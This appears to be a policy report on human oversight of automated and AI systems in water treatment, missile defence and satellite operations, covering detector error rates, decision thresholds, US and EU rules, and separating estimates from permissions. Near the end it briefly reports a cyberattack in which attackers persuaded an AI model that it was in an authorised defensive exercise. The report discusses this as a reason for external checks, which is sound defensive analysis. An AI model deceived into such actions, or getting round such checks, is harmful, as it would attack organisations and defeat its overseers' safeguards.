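Good evidence about learned detectors in infrastructure is scarce. In a 2020 paper on the difficulties of using them in industrial plants, Ahmed, Raman and Mathur observed that researchers usually test them on recorded data or in simulations, and rarely on a live plant. One of the more realistic tests, although it dates from 2017, used a small but real water-treatment plant in Singapore that researchers built to study cyberattacks. They recorded 51 sensors and actuators (pumps, valves and similar devices) every second for 11 days. The plant ran normally for the first seven days, and over the next four the researchers carried out 36 attacks, such as falsifying the water level in a tank.

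In *Anomaly Detection for a Water Treatment System Using Unsupervised Machine Learning*, Inoue, Yamagata and colleagues (2017) trained a neural network on the normal days and tested it on the rest. Its precision was 0.983 and its recall 0.678, measured second by second. An older method, a one-class support vector machine, detected slightly more of the attack time (recall 0.699) but raised more false alarms (precision 0.925).

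The neural network's precision looks excellent, but attacks took up about 12% of the test. In 100,000 seconds, there would be about 12,000 seconds of attack, of which the network would catch about 8,140. A precision of 0.983 then implies about 140 false alarms in the remaining 88,000 seconds, a false-positive rate of

140 ÷ 88,000 ≈ 0.0016, or 0.16%

In normal operation, the network would wrongly flag nearly 140 seconds a day, though merging neighbouring seconds would reduce the number of alarms. If attacks took up only one second in 10,000, its precision would be about 4%. Attacks would probably be even rarer at most real plants.

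The software analysed the recordings afterwards, so nobody acted on its alarms. The test shows that a machine-learning detector can find many attacks on a real plant, but not whether its alarms would have helped the staff. It also doesn't justify letting the software shut off the water, because an operator would often have time to check a suspicious level reading by looking at the tank.

### What happened at Oldsmar?

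On 5 February 2021, an operator at the water-treatment plant in Oldsmar, Florida, reported that someone had taken control of his computer remotely. The setting for sodium hydroxide, which makes water less acidic but is dangerous in large amounts, had risen from 100 parts per million to 11,100. The operator immediately changed it back. The local sheriff described the event as a cyberattack, and it became a standard example of the threat to water systems.

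That account is now in dispute. In 2023, Al Braithwaite, Oldsmar's city manager at the time of the incident, called it a "non-event" and said the FBI had concluded that an employee probably caused the change by accident. The FBI said only that it could not confirm that a targeted intrusion had started the incident. Oldsmar is therefore poor evidence of a successful attack, or of an operator defeating one, though this doesn't prove the employee was responsible.

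As with a satellite's compromised radio channel, the right response didn't depend on who was responsible, because the operator had to restore the setting either way. City officials said the water would have taken more than a day to reach customers and that other sensors would have detected the change in its acidity. A fixed upper limit could also have blocked the new setting.

### What guidance and law require of people

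In their December 2025 guidance, CISA and its partner agencies advise operators to limit AI's active control of important industrial equipment unless there is a human in the loop, because problems can escalate before staff notice them. They add that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions". People remain responsible for physical safety whatever software they use.

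The guidance also covers the work that people must do to make this control meaningful. Staff should:

- learn how the AI can fail, and compare its expected false alarms with the number of real problems
- practise checking its output against other sensors or their own observations, such as a machine's vibration
- keep the skills to run the plant without AI
- decide beforehand when poor performance should make the plant return to ordinary automation or manual control
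- record the AI's inputs and outputs so that they can investigate its decisions later

CISA and its partners give the example of software that predicts a generator's failure 30 days ahead. False alarms must be rare, and each alarm must give staff enough context to act on it. In a related example, the software can read the plant's data but can't change its controls. The worst likely result of a false alarm is that someone replaces a part too early.

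The guidance is voluntary and leaves a lot to the operator. It says "limit" rather than "prohibit", sets no maximum false-alarm rate and doesn't list the actions that need approval. It acknowledges that some industrial controllers already run small trained models for tasks such as detecting anomalies and keeping equipment in a safe state. It also suggests that anomaly detection could replace some fixed safety thresholds as operators gain experience. Companies that sell security products for industrial plants, including Darktrace and Nozomi Networks, contributed to the document, although its advice is more cautious than sales material would be.

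The European Union's AI Act will impose legal duties on high-risk AI, which includes AI used as a safety component in managing road traffic, critical digital infrastructure, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. A system that monitors water pressure to prevent an accident is one example. Software used only for cybersecurity doesn't count as a safety component, so a detector that looks only for intruders may fall outside this category. Ordinary relays should fall outside the Act, because its definition of AI isn't meant to cover systems that only follow rules written by people.

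Article 14 requires developers of high-risk systems to make effective human oversight possible. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, watch for malfunctions, interpret its output and remember that they may trust it too much. They must also be able to ignore or reverse its decisions and stop it safely. The organisation using the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and support them.

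The Act doesn't require a person to approve every action. A system could adjust a valve by itself while a trained operator supervised it, as long as the operator could intervene effectively. Oversight must be proportionate to the risk, the system's autonomy and how people use it. A stop button might be adequate for a process that takes hours, but it couldn't prevent a mistaken disconnection that takes a tenth of a second. To prevent that, engineers would have to limit the system's actions in advance.

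These duties were set to start on 2 August 2026. The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) that an amendment has postponed the high-risk rules to 2 December 2027 for the uses that the Act lists individually, including critical infrastructure, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules, such as lifts.

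## What if there is no time to ask a person?

A protective relay has to act without human approval, because a short circuit can damage equipment in less than a second. Supporters of military autonomy make a similar argument for satellites and missile defences, but "no time" can mean several things. The radio signal may take too long to arrive, the satellite may be out of contact, an enemy may be jamming the link, or people may need time to decide. These delays range from a fraction of a second to several hours, and they aren't equally good reasons to leave a decision to a machine.

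### Four kinds of delay

The June 2026 essay on authority in The Space Review mainly blames signal travel. It imagines an American early-warning satellite in geostationary orbit with only seconds to escape an approaching object, and argues that a "massive light-time delay" makes human control physically impossible. But geostationary orbit is only about 36,000 kilometres up, and a radio signal covers that distance in

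35,786 km ÷ 299,792 km/s ≈ 0.12 seconds

Data from a satellite in geostationary orbit could reach the ground and a command could return in about 0.24 seconds, or 2.4% of a ten-second warning. That delay is too short to rule out human control, although the much longer delay to a probe near Pluto does rule it out.

An instant decision wouldn't save the satellite in this example. If its engine could accelerate it by 0.1 metres per second every second, which is strong for a large satellite, it would move only 5 metres in 10 seconds, or 500 metres in 100 seconds. A useful dodge therefore needs minutes of warning, which might also give a person time to approve it. Speed matters more for responses that work immediately, such as covering a sensor to protect it from a laser.

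The essay also mentions jamming and the time it takes to get approval, which are more serious obstacles.

| Delay | Typical length | How to reduce it |
|---|---|---|
| Signal travel | 0.24 seconds to geostationary orbit and back | Nothing can |
| Gap in contact | Often more than an hour for a low satellite with one ground station; normally none in geostationary orbit | More ground stations, or relays through other satellites |
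| Jamming | As long as the enemy can keep it up | Narrower radio beams, changes of frequency, alternative links |
| Human deliberation | Seconds for a rehearsed yes or no, minutes for a conference | Practice, clear authority, decisions made beforehand |

Gaps in contact are a good reason to let a satellite protect itself, as safe mode does. Jamming is harder to plan for because the enemy chooses when it starts. If losing contact gave a satellite permission to use a weapon, a jammer or a broken antenna could trigger that permission. The essay proposes that satellites keep a secure record of what they do while out of contact, so that commanders can review it later. The record would help commanders find mistakes but not undo them.

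When the link works, deliberation is usually the longest delay. The American officers who faced the false attack warning of November 1979 took about six minutes to dismiss it. Sometimes the obstacle is authority rather than time. *Sensor-to-shooter is a decision, not a wire* (Gopalaswamy and Dant, 2026) describes how drones flew over an air base in Virginia on 17 consecutive nights in December 2023. Faster software would not have solved the problem, because the base detected the drones but couldn't establish their intent, and nobody had the authority to act.

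### Two minutes to stop a missile

Space-based interceptors are the hardest case for human approval. They would destroy missiles during the boost phase, while the engines are still burning. In 2003, an American Physical Society study group estimated that this phase lasts about three minutes for a typical solid-fuel long-range missile and about four for a liquid-fuel one.

Suppose that satellites need 60 seconds to detect a launch and plot the missile's path, and that an interceptor travels at 4 kilometres per second. The farthest it can reach is

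range = 4 km/s × (burn time − 60 seconds − decision time)

If the decision to fire at a solid-fuel missile is instant, an interceptor in orbit has 120 seconds to fly and a range of 480 kilometres. Each second spent deciding shortens that range by 4 kilometres. A shorter range requires more interceptors in orbit, because most of them are far from the launch site at any moment. Halving the range cuts the area each interceptor covers to a quarter, so the defence needs about four times as many.

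| Time to decide | Range, solid fuel | Interceptors needed | Range, liquid fuel | Interceptors needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 seconds | 480 km | 1× | 720 km | 1× |
| 10 seconds | 440 km | 1.2× | 680 km | 1.1× |
| 30 seconds | 360 km | 1.8× | 600 km | 1.4× |
| 60 seconds | 240 km | 4× | 480 km | 2.3× |
| 120 seconds | 0 km | Impossible | 240 km | 9× |

These rough figures leave out the time the interceptor takes to accelerate, and an enemy could build missiles that burn out sooner. But on these assumptions, half a minute of human deliberation would make the defence more expensive but still possible.

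It is less clear what a person could learn in half a minute. A minute after launch, trackers can't yet tell where a missile will land, and it may look much like a rocket carrying a satellite. China alone launches dozens of rockets into orbit every year. More tracking data would help, as it did during the Soviet exercise of March 1980, but an interceptor might have to launch before that data was available. The most useful evidence would be information collected beforehand, such as launch notices and intelligence about the other country's intentions.

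A person could use that information to approve the defence against a single launch, or against an attack as a whole, but would not have time to approve every shot in a large attack. If 300 missiles took off together and one officer had 30 seconds, the officer would have a tenth of a second for each missile. Gopalaswamy and Dant point out that the system would also have to choose an interceptor for each missile, leave some missiles to later defences and ignore decoys. Only software could do this in time, and people would have to set its rules before the attack, including which launch areas they cover, how many interceptors to keep in reserve and what to do about an announced space launch.

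The system could also fire first and let a person stop the interceptor during its flight. With a two-minute flight, an officer might have more than a minute to call it off, and the incoming missile's path would become clearer in the meantime. A false alarm would still waste the interceptor, and other countries might see the launch. Calling off the interceptor also requires a radio link that an enemy could jam, so the designers would have to decide whether an interceptor that lost contact should continue or abort.

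### What is planned for Golden Dome

The United States intends to build such interceptors for Golden Dome, a missile-defence programme that President Trump ordered in January 2025. The existing defence of the US homeland is meant to stop an attack by North Korea or Iran. Atlantic Council's *Golden Dome is the missile defense the US needs*, which supports the programme, says the new system should also stop ballistic, hypersonic and advanced cruise missiles from China and Russia. Twelve companies have agreements worth up to $3.2 billion to develop prototype interceptors by 2028.

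Gopalaswamy and Dant quote the programme's manager, General Michael Guetlein, as saying in September 2026 that the system can be "100% human-in-the-loop" in peacetime, and that "we can move more and more toward more and more automation" as the threat accelerates.

There is a good statistical reason for this plan. Suppose that software detects 99% of attacking missiles and wrongly flags 1% of harmless rockets as attacks. If one launch in 10,000 is an attack in peacetime, about 1% of the software's attack warnings will be true. If half of all launches are attacks during a war, 99% of the warnings will be true. The software's error rates are the same in both cases, but the base rate of attacks has changed.

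The plan is weakest against a surprise attack, because the system would still be in its peacetime setting. An officer would have to approve the defence within seconds, after months or years of only false alarms.

The Pentagon is also looking for software to speed up warnings. *Pentagon looks to AI to identify space and missile threats* (Peck, 2026) describes a request from the Defense Innovation Unit, which brings commercial technology into the military. The unit wants software that combines radar, satellite images, live video and intelligence reports, and can distinguish objects flying close together, which existing tools do poorly. Proposals were due on 24 September.

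The software must display its results within five seconds of receiving the data, and preferably within two. Its alerts should carry confidence scores and support an analyst in the loop, a person on the loop, or an automated workflow. An automated workflow could range from pointing another sensor at the object to preparing an interceptor, and these actions need very different levels of confidence.

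In the example above, five seconds of processing would reduce an interceptor's range by only 20 kilometres, so quick software could leave more time for people. The software's confidence scores would be harder to trust. If it gives 100 alerts a confidence of 95%, about 95 of them should be true. Weather forecasters can check their probabilities this way because they see the next day's weather, but there are hardly any real attacks to check missile alerts against. Developers would have to rely on tests and simulations, which might leave out the conditions that cause false alarms.

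Golden Dome's command system, meant for the defence of the United States, could later go to US forces overseas as well, according to Aviation Week's *Wider Roles Eyed For Golden Dome Command And Control*. Patriot's automatic mode also came from a system with a different job, which it did far above any friendly aircraft.

The programme's funding is unsettled. Gopalaswamy and Dant report the programme's warning that a budget impasse could halt it. In December 2026, the White House was asking Congress for an exemption in the next stopgap funding bill, according to Defense Daily's *Pentagon Sets Milestones For Establishing AUTOWARCOM, As NDAA Support Looks Tenuous*.

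### Who decides that the threat has accelerated?

Gopalaswamy and Dant compare Guetlein's plan to a slider and ask who would move it, which targets the system would then engage by itself, which it would reject, and what would happen if an enemy learned what moves the slider. They support Golden Dome, which they call "the right program", and accept automatic interception in a large attack. They complain that the government has ordered sensors and interceptors but, judging by the published awards, not the rules that connect them or the tests of those rules. They write partly from the point of view of companies that want this work, but their questions are good whoever gets the contract.

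One answer is for a commander to move the slider hours or days before any shot, with time to consult others and examine the evidence. This single decision would be much better informed than one made during the boost phase, but it would cover every launch the system detected until somebody moved the slider back.

Software could instead change the setting when it detected signs of an attack. That would be faster, but one error could then both raise the alert level and supply the targets. Software might have treated the false missile counts of June 1980, which jumped from two to 200, as a rapidly growing threat and relaxed human control just when people were needed to catch the error. A safer design would require evidence from a source that the same error couldn't affect.

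An adversary could manipulate either arrangement in two ways. It could fire decoys or jam a few satellites to make the United States switch to automatic mode, then launch cheap rockets so that the system fires interceptors at them. Or it could avoid doing anything suspicious before a real attack, so that the system stayed in its slower peacetime setting. A commander might notice such a trick by considering the political situation, but could also be fooled. Keeping the exact triggers secret would make manipulation harder, but it would also make it harder for other countries to predict what the system might do.

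### A siren and an interceptor

Gopalaswamy and Dant suggest Israel's civil warning system as a model. A radar detection can trigger a public warning within seconds without anyone approving it, because officials wrote the rules in advance and have tested them against thousands of real launches. In this report's terms, the warning is a pre-authorised action.

The comparison supports writing the rules early, but it doesn't show that an interceptor could safely follow them. After a false siren, people spend some time in a shelter and lose a little confidence in the next warning. Officials can also cancel a false alarm, although, as Hawaii found in 2018, they need to have a correction ready. Nobody can undo an interceptor's collision with a rocket, and if the rocket was carrying another country's satellite or astronauts, that country would have lost them to an American weapon and might see this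 as an act of war.

A missed warning can also kill many people, so it makes sense to sound a siren even on weak evidence. Missing a nuclear missile would be far worse, which is the best argument for automatic interception. But later defences may still stop the missile, while a person who hears no siren may have no other protection.

The two systems also differ in how much evidence from real attacks supports them. Israel's officials can compare each warning with where the rocket landed and correct the rules. The designers of a space-based interceptor can test it against targets they launch, but they have no similar record of real attacks. They would have to show both that it hits missiles and that it does not fire at harmless rockets. Testing the latter would require many trials during ordinary launches, with the weapon disabled.

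### What US policy requires

The main US policy on such weapons is Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon first issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023. Its text does not require a human in the loop, and Horowitz (2025), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems*, calls the requirement a myth. Officials nevertheless often describe the directive as a promise to keep a human in the loop. In June 2026, a Defense Department official told NOTUS, for *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, that under the directive a human operator "has always been in the loop".

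Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), the directive's 2023 edition, distinguishes three kinds of weapon:

- A semi-autonomous weapon engages only the targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected.
- An autonomous weapon can select and engage targets by itself once someone has activated it.
- An operator-supervised autonomous weapon does the same, but its operators can stop it before it causes unacceptable damage.

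The directive allows all three. It requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but they don't have to exercise that judgment immediately before each shot. A commander might do so by deciding where to activate a weapon, for how long, and against which kinds of target. The word "appropriate" allows a ship's defences to fire automatically at incoming missiles while another weapon needs approval, but it also makes the rule hard to enforce because people can disagree about what it means.

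The military must also test a weapon realistically, including against an enemy who tries to fool it. The weapon must either finish its attack within the time and area its commander intended, or stop or request further instructions. Operators need clear ways to switch its functions on and off. Most autonomous weapons also need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before they enter service, although the deputy defence secretary can waive this review if the military need is urgent.

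The senior review is not required for supervised weapons that protect staffed bases, or vehicles with people on board, against attacks too fast or too numerous for people to handle individually. This exemption applies only to "local defense" against objects such as missiles, not people. Defending a whole country from orbit is hard to describe as local, so Golden Dome's interceptors would probably need the review. The Pentagon might argue otherwise, because the exemption includes networks in which the weapon is far from the base it protects.

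The directive is weaker on some of the actions most likely to cause trouble in orbit. It doesn't apply to unarmed craft, so it wouldn't govern a warning satellite that dodged a foreign one. Automatically jamming the other country's satellite could count as non-lethal force against equipment, which needs no senior review. Software that only produces threat alerts may not count as a weapon system, even if its alerts set off an automatic response. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that the Pentagon should treat the whole chain from detecting a target to attacking it as a weapon system.

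On 5 June 2026, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive and ordered a review every year afterwards. The deadline passed on 3 September. By early December there was no public sign of a new edition, though the Pentagon may have written one without releasing it. Retired general Jack Shanahan told Breaking Defense that three months was enough for modest changes but not for a proper overhaul. Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) wrote to the defence secretary that he worried about the risks of a rapid update, and asked what would protect troops and allies if the new edition shortened testing or limited human judgment.

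Congress may put part of the existing policy into law. Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* reports that a Senate committee's draft defence bill uses the policy's phrase, "appropriate levels of human judgment", and adds that people must have ultimate responsibility for the use of force. Such a law would make the policy harder for a future administration to abandon, but it wouldn't require anyone to approve each shot.

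Meanwhile, the Pentagon is trying to adopt autonomous weapons faster. In September, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command, which would bring the military's drone programmes together. An internal memo sets a target of October 2027 for the command to begin operating, according to *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026). The memo's deadlines cover matters such as choosing a commander, career paths and purchasing powers, not human judgment over the use of force.

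Written safeguards also depend on people to apply them. The directive requires weapons that use AI to follow the Pentagon's responsible-AI strategy. In October 2026, the Government Accountability Office published a survey of ten officials, each working on a different military AI project. Four said their project's requirements weren't aligned with the Pentagon's principles for responsible AI, and three didn't know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system after it entered service. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) adds that the office responsible for teaching those principles had filled only three of its ten posts by February, too few to give much help to more than 300 projects. The ten projects surveyed are a small sample, and some were at an early stage.

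## Should AI be confined to routine work?

The Pentagon's rules let officials decide how much human judgment is "appropriate" for each weapon. Satellite operators face a similar question about their everyday work, and one common answer is to give AI the routine tasks and leave the important decisions to people. Hardly anyone objects to software that sorts telemetry, but people disagree about what else AI should do and which tasks count as routine.

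### Three views of the division of work

David Finkleman, who was chief technical officer of US Space Command and NORAD for nearly 20 years, would have AI advise human decision-makers. He argued in SpaceNews that AI does well where data are plentiful and patterns recur, but that dangerous changes in a satellite's orbit are rare, one-off events. There may never be enough of them to train on, so more data or better algorithms might not help much. He would have software flag possible anomalies and experienced operators interpret them. He also suggests controlling the number of satellites and tracking them more often, which would leave less to automate.

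Finkleman's argument is convincing for diagnosis. A one-off event is new to the operators too, but they can reason from physics, read the mission plan or telephone a colleague. The argument is weaker for responses, because some, such as safe mode, work without a diagnosis.

The second view is that machines should act alone within limits people set beforehand. John Horack, who holds a chair in aerospace policy at Ohio State University, told Kratos that satellites' autonomy will exist within "an envelope and boundary condition set by people on the ground". He helped build NASA's Compton Gamma Ray Observatory, which looked for unpredictable flashes of gamma rays. When it detected one, an automated network alerted other spacecraft, and some turned their telescopes towards it without waiting for instructions. A false alarm wasted a little observing time. Horack considers a satellite that encourages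 the military to attack something "a whole different story". His examples show why a single rule for all AI would be too crude, since the same detector could safely point a telescope but not a weapon.

Al Tadros, chief technology officer of the space technology company Redwire, worries that an AI with the best available information could still make a misguided decision. He told Kratos that even the best AI will need a supervisory layer of fault protection to keep it from doing permanent harm.

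Martin Halliwell argues for the third view, that AI should run most operations because fleets are outgrowing their staff. He says that no ground team can watch thousands of satellites in real time, and that a mid-size constellation can face dozens of close-approach warnings a day, more than people can evaluate one by one. But if each warning took ten minutes, one person could evaluate 50 in a little over eight hours. The real work is greater, because the predictions keep changing and manoeuvres need planning. Even so, the obstacle for a constellation of that size is probably the cost of staff.

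The argument is much stronger for the fleets that companies are planning. On 25 November 2026, the FCC conditionally approved SpaceX's plan for Starmind, a network of up to a million satellites that would process data in orbit. If each satellite manoeuvred about three times a month, as Starlink satellites do now, a network of a million would make about 100,000 manoeuvres a day. Spending ten minutes checking each one would take more than 2,000 eight-hour shifts a day. A million is the maximum, though. International Business Times UK's *Donald Trump's FCC Clears Elon Musk's Million-Satellite Plan* reports that SpaceX has until 2033 to put the first satellite into service and until 2040 to complete the network, and that Amazon questioned whether it could.

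Daniele Bellomi, an executive at the software company Intella, argues that the main cost of running satellites is the daily work of confirming that nothing is wrong. Writing in SatNews in May 2026, he cited the experience of Planet, a company that photographs the Earth. Its SkySat fleet grew from three satellites to 15 in three years, while automation cut operators' active hours by two-thirds, a 15-fold reduction per satellite. He also cited a survey in which operators said that manual work becomes "unsafe or uneconomical" beyond five to ten satellites, but he didn't say who ran the survey or how many people they interviewed.

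Bellomi raises the objection that a team that automates the boring 80% of its work might get worse at handling the dangerous 20%, and that a single missed warning sign can ruin a geostationary satellite worth $200 million to $400 million. He replies that he wants the next dollar to go to routine work, without taking money from anomaly detection. That answers the objection as far as budgets go, but staff who rarely deal with faults also lose practice.

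Phillip Cunio, an engineering professor at George Mason University, told Kratos that an operator could staff for the worst case, when the most satellites need attention at short notice. This could use up much of the saving from automation. If 1,000 satellites each needed help once every 100 days, a team would have ten cases on an average day, but a solar storm might produce 300 in an hour.

Several advocates of more automation have a financial interest in it. Halliwell is a partner in a private equity firm that invests in space companies, and Intella sells software that automates routine monitoring. Chiara Manfletti runs Neuraspace, which sells space traffic management. In The Space Report's *Artificial intelligence shows vast potential for tackling old space problems*, she says "we want to take the human out of the loop". Their interests don't make them wrong, and the SkySat figures come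 from a company that had to run the satellites itself. But labour savings are easier to measure than the avoidance of a rare disaster, so the evidence for automation will tend to look stronger than that for caution.

Halliwell's position is also milder than Manfletti's slogan, because he writes that operators still set the rules, review anomalies and can step in. Halliwell and Horack therefore differ mostly about how wide the limits should be.

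### What counts as routine?

A routine task is usually a frequent and familiar one, but that says little about how much harm a mistake would do.

| | Minor consequences | Serious consequences |
|---|---|---|
| Frequent | Adjusting a radio beam | Avoiding a collision near a crewed space station |
| Rare | Turning a telescope towards an unusual flash | Firing an interceptor |

Avoidance manoeuvres by Starlink satellites are among the most routine operations in orbit. Near a space station, the software would use the same calculation and about as much propellant as elsewhere, but the satellite's new path could force controllers to move a station with astronauts on board. War on the Rocks lists China's complaint about Starlink among the disputes that have brought close approaches before the United Nations. A rule that allowed AI to do only frequent tasks would permit this manoeuvre even near a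 station, yet forbid a rare but harmless one such as turning a telescope.

The consequences of a task can also change suddenly. Halliwell's best example of work for AI is managing the network, because the satellites, their radio links and customers' demand change constantly, and no person could keep recalculating the routes. On most days, a bad choice briefly slows somebody's connection. The Space Review's *Decisions without deciders* points out that in a crisis, the same settings could determine which military unit or hospital stays connected.

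Small steps can also add up to a serious act. Burak Oktenli, an independent researcher on machine authority, argued in an essay for the Modern War Institute at West Point that checking each action in isolation cannot reveal where a sequence is heading. Suppose a satellite may change its orbit by up to 1 kilometre at a time without approval. Twenty permitted changes could bring it alongside a foreign military satellite. The operator would also need to limit the total change, or how close the satellite may come to others.

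### When is an alarm worth acting on?

A better test than frequency is to compare the harm from acting on a false alarm with the harm from ignoring a true one. Suppose an alarm has a probability p of being true. Let C be the cost of acting if it is false, and L the loss that acting prevents if it is true, after subtracting the cost of the action. Acting then has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C, and waiting has an expected cost of p × L. Acting is cheaper on average when

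p × L > (1 − p) × C

Solving for p gives the decision threshold, which the probability must exceed:

p* = C ÷ (C + L)

In the earlier example of an engineer reviewing alarms, about 15% of those that passed the review were true. The table applies the formula to an alarm that passed, using invented costs for three responses.

| Response | C | L | Threshold p* | Expected cost of acting | Expected cost of waiting |
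|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Record extra data | 1 | 1,000 | 0.1% | 0.85 | 150 |
| Enter safe mode | 10,000 | 100,000 | 9% | 8,500 | 15,000 |
| Fire thrusters near a foreign satellite | 1,000,000 | 100,000 | 91% | 850,000 | 15,000 |

At 15%, the satellite should record the extra data and enter safe mode, but it shouldn't fire its thrusters, because another country might take the burn for a hostile act.

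The formula also shows when a person's review is useful. In this example, an alarm had only a 1% chance of being true before the engineer looked at it, which was enough to justify recording data but not safe mode. The engineer's review raised that chance enough to justify safe mode. A second engineer's review raised it to 77%, which is still too low for the burn, so only the first review changed a decision.

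If ten of 1,000 alarms are real faults, never entering safe mode would cost 10 × 100,000 = 1,000,000. If one engineer reviewed each alarm, the satellite would enter safe mode needlessly about 50 times and miss one fault, at a cost of about 595,000. The review saves about 405 per alarm, so it is worthwhile if the engineer's time costs less than that and the satellite can survive the wait.

An operator's threshold can reveal how it values a collision. SpaceX moves its satellites at a probability of 3 in 10 million. If a manoeuvre removes the whole risk, the formula implies

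L ÷ C = (1 − 0.0000003) ÷ 0.0000003 ≈ 3.3 million

SpaceX therefore acts as if a collision were about 3.3 million times as bad as a manoeuvre. The industry's threshold, a 1 in 10,000 chance of collision, implies a ratio of about 10,000. If a manoeuvre removed only half the risk, SpaceX's ratio would double to about 6.7 million.

Advanced Television's *Starlink explains real risks of orbital collision* (2025) quotes SpaceX as telling the FCC that its satellites' manoeuvres "carry considerable cost". If one manoeuvre cost $100, the threshold would imply that a collision costs about $330 million. That is probably far more than two small satellites are worth, but it could be reasonable if it included years of danger from debris. SpaceX may also have chosen a low threshold to reassure regulators, so the ratio is only a rough guide to what it thinks a collision would cost.

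In a letter to SpaceNews, a reader objects that at a threshold of 1 in 10,000, a collision almost certainly wouldn't have happened, so no one can prove that a manoeuvre made any difference. That is true of single cases, but the formula justifies manoeuvres in the same way that people justify buying fire insurance for houses that almost certainly won't burn down. An operator still can't check whether its threshold is right by looking at what happened after each manoeuvre.

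### Where the formula fails

The calculation needs a calibrated probability, one that matches how often such alarms turn out to be true. An anomaly score of 90% doesn't qualify unless somebody has checked such scores against real outcomes. An operator that has investigated 20 similar alarms and found three real faults can estimate a rate of 15%, but the true rate could plausibly be from 3% to 38%. With the invented costs, that range is too wide to settle the decision about safe mode, but it wouldn't change the other two decisions.

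Collision probabilities have a similar problem. In April 2021, a dead weather satellite was about to pass near an old rocket body. Carnegie Endowment (2023) reports that the European Union's tracking service put the chance of a collision at one in five, while other analysts put it at one in 50. The two objects missed each other, and neither could manoeuvre. Had one been a working satellite, an operator with a threshold of 1 in 10,000 would have moved it on either estimate. With a threshold of 9%, the decision would have depended on which analysts the operator believed. Hejduk and Snow (2024), in *Setting the Bar for the Replacement of the Probability of Collision Metric*, note that researchers have criticised the measure and proposed alternatives, but that many of the proposals do not go beyond theory.

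An operator may also leave out costs that fall on others. Suppose that the burn near a foreign satellite costs its operator only 100 in propellant and lost service, and that the other 999,900 falls on other operators and governments. An operator that counted only its own costs would calculate

p* = 100 ÷ (100 + 100,000) ≈ 0.1%

It would then fire the thrusters on a 15% alarm, although the threshold for everyone together is 91%. The law does little to correct this. Libnanews' *SpaceX: a million satellites for AI, who will pay the price of orbit?* (2026) points out that an operator that avoids someone else's satellite has no automatic right to compensation for the extra cost if there is no collision.

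The formula can give absurd answers when losses are catastrophic. If L rises to a trillion and C stays at a million, the threshold falls to one in a million, and the formula justifies the burn even when the alarm is almost certainly false. With nuclear weapons, C is catastrophic too, because retaliating after a false alarm would start the war that the warning system is meant to prevent. The threshold would be 50% if the two disasters were equally bad and 91% if acting wrongly were ten times worse, but nobody can measure them well enough to choose between those thresholds. The formula also compares average losses, which suits an operator that makes many small decisions but not one that a single loss could ruin. A company that took 100 gambles, each with a 1% chance of bankruptcy, would have only a 37% chance of surviving them all.

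An enemy can make the probability that an alarm is true unreliable by triggering fake alarms. If 15 of every 100 alarms are true and the enemy adds 900 fake ones, the share of true alarms falls to 1.5%, which is below the threshold for safe mode. An operator that keeps responding will lose its satellite's services hundreds of times unnecessarily, but if it stops responding, the enemy can carry out a real attack. The operator's past records wouldn't help much, because the enemy can change its behaviour at any time.

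### Separating the estimate from the permission

Even when a calculation is correct, someone must still decide who may act on it. Oktenli divides collision avoidance into three layers. The evidence layer estimates where the objects are and how uncertain that estimate is. The decision layer compares possible responses, including their downsides and the remaining risk. The authority layer determines which kinds of manoeuvre the machine may start, under what conditions, and who can veto, extend or withdraw that permission.

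The decision threshold is part of the decision layer. Suppose new tracking data raise the chance that an approaching object is dangerous from 15% to 95%. The burn near the foreign satellite would then be the best response under the invented costs. The authority layer could still require approval before the machine makes the burn, perhaps because the operator doubts the 95% estimate or may have underestimated how the other country would react.

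Oktenli worries that automation can merge these layers without anyone noticing. If software fires the thrusters whenever a probability passes a threshold, an engineer who lowers the threshold also gives the machine permission to fire them more often, so a decision about authority looks like a technical setting.

He thinks requiring a person to approve every small correction could be dangerous with a large fleet, so he would authorise minor, reversible adjustments in advance. He would require stronger evidence, coordination or a person's fresh approval for larger changes of orbit, manoeuvres near protected regions and cases where another operator's intent is unclear.

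He also proposes that a machine's authority should shrink when its information gets worse, for example because the tracking data are old, two models disagree or the other operator can't be reached. A shortage of time alone shouldn't give the machine more freedom. These rules would prevent an operator or a program from using a lack of information to justify emergency powers. But poor data are sometimes a sign of danger, and an enemy could jam the data to paralyse a satellite, so Oktenli would still allow the safest response that people had authorised for such conditions. Such a response might be to turn edge-on, as the Starlink satellite did when it had too little time to use its thrusters.

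Oktenli's essay for the Modern War Institute proposes putting the final check outside the AI. He cites a cyberattack on about 30 organisations, disclosed in November 2025, in which the attackers persuaded an AI model that it was taking part in an authorised defensive exercise. The same trick can defeat a safeguard inside the model. On a satellite, a separate controller could block any burn above a fixed size, whatever reasons the AI gave. A deceived AI could still make a smaller burn that caused harm.

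He would also have the system pause before a high-stakes action and abort if permission didn't arrive in time. That suits a weapon, but doing nothing isn't always safe. Eurasia Review's *Spacecraft Cannot Wait For Earth, Their Authority Must Be Decided Before Launch* contrasts a rover, which can often stop and wait, with a capsule returning to Earth, which has to keep steering as it falls through the atmosphere, even while hot gas around it blocks the radio. The Artemis II crew lost radio contact this way in April 2026. Engineers therefore need to choose a default action for each phase of a mission.

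Oktenli has a stake in these ideas. *Quantifying the Sim-to-Real Governance Gap* lists four provisional US patents and directs readers to a website for simulations of AUTHREX, his framework for machine authority. The June 2026 essay in The Space Review that called for an "authority architecture" also draws on AUTHREX, so it isn't independent support for his approach. His separation of the three layers is still useful, and an operator could adopt it without using AUTHREX.

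### Registers, logs and audits

A limit in one operator's software doesn't help other operators unless they know about it. In an interview with Kratos, Jesús Bernal Allende, head of the consultancy IURUS, proposed a public register of these limits. Before two satellites came close to each other, either operator could look up what the other's software was allowed to do, what it prioritized and when a person could override it. Independent certification would set the limits. Operators would be responsible for anything their software did within them and couldn't shift the blame to the software.

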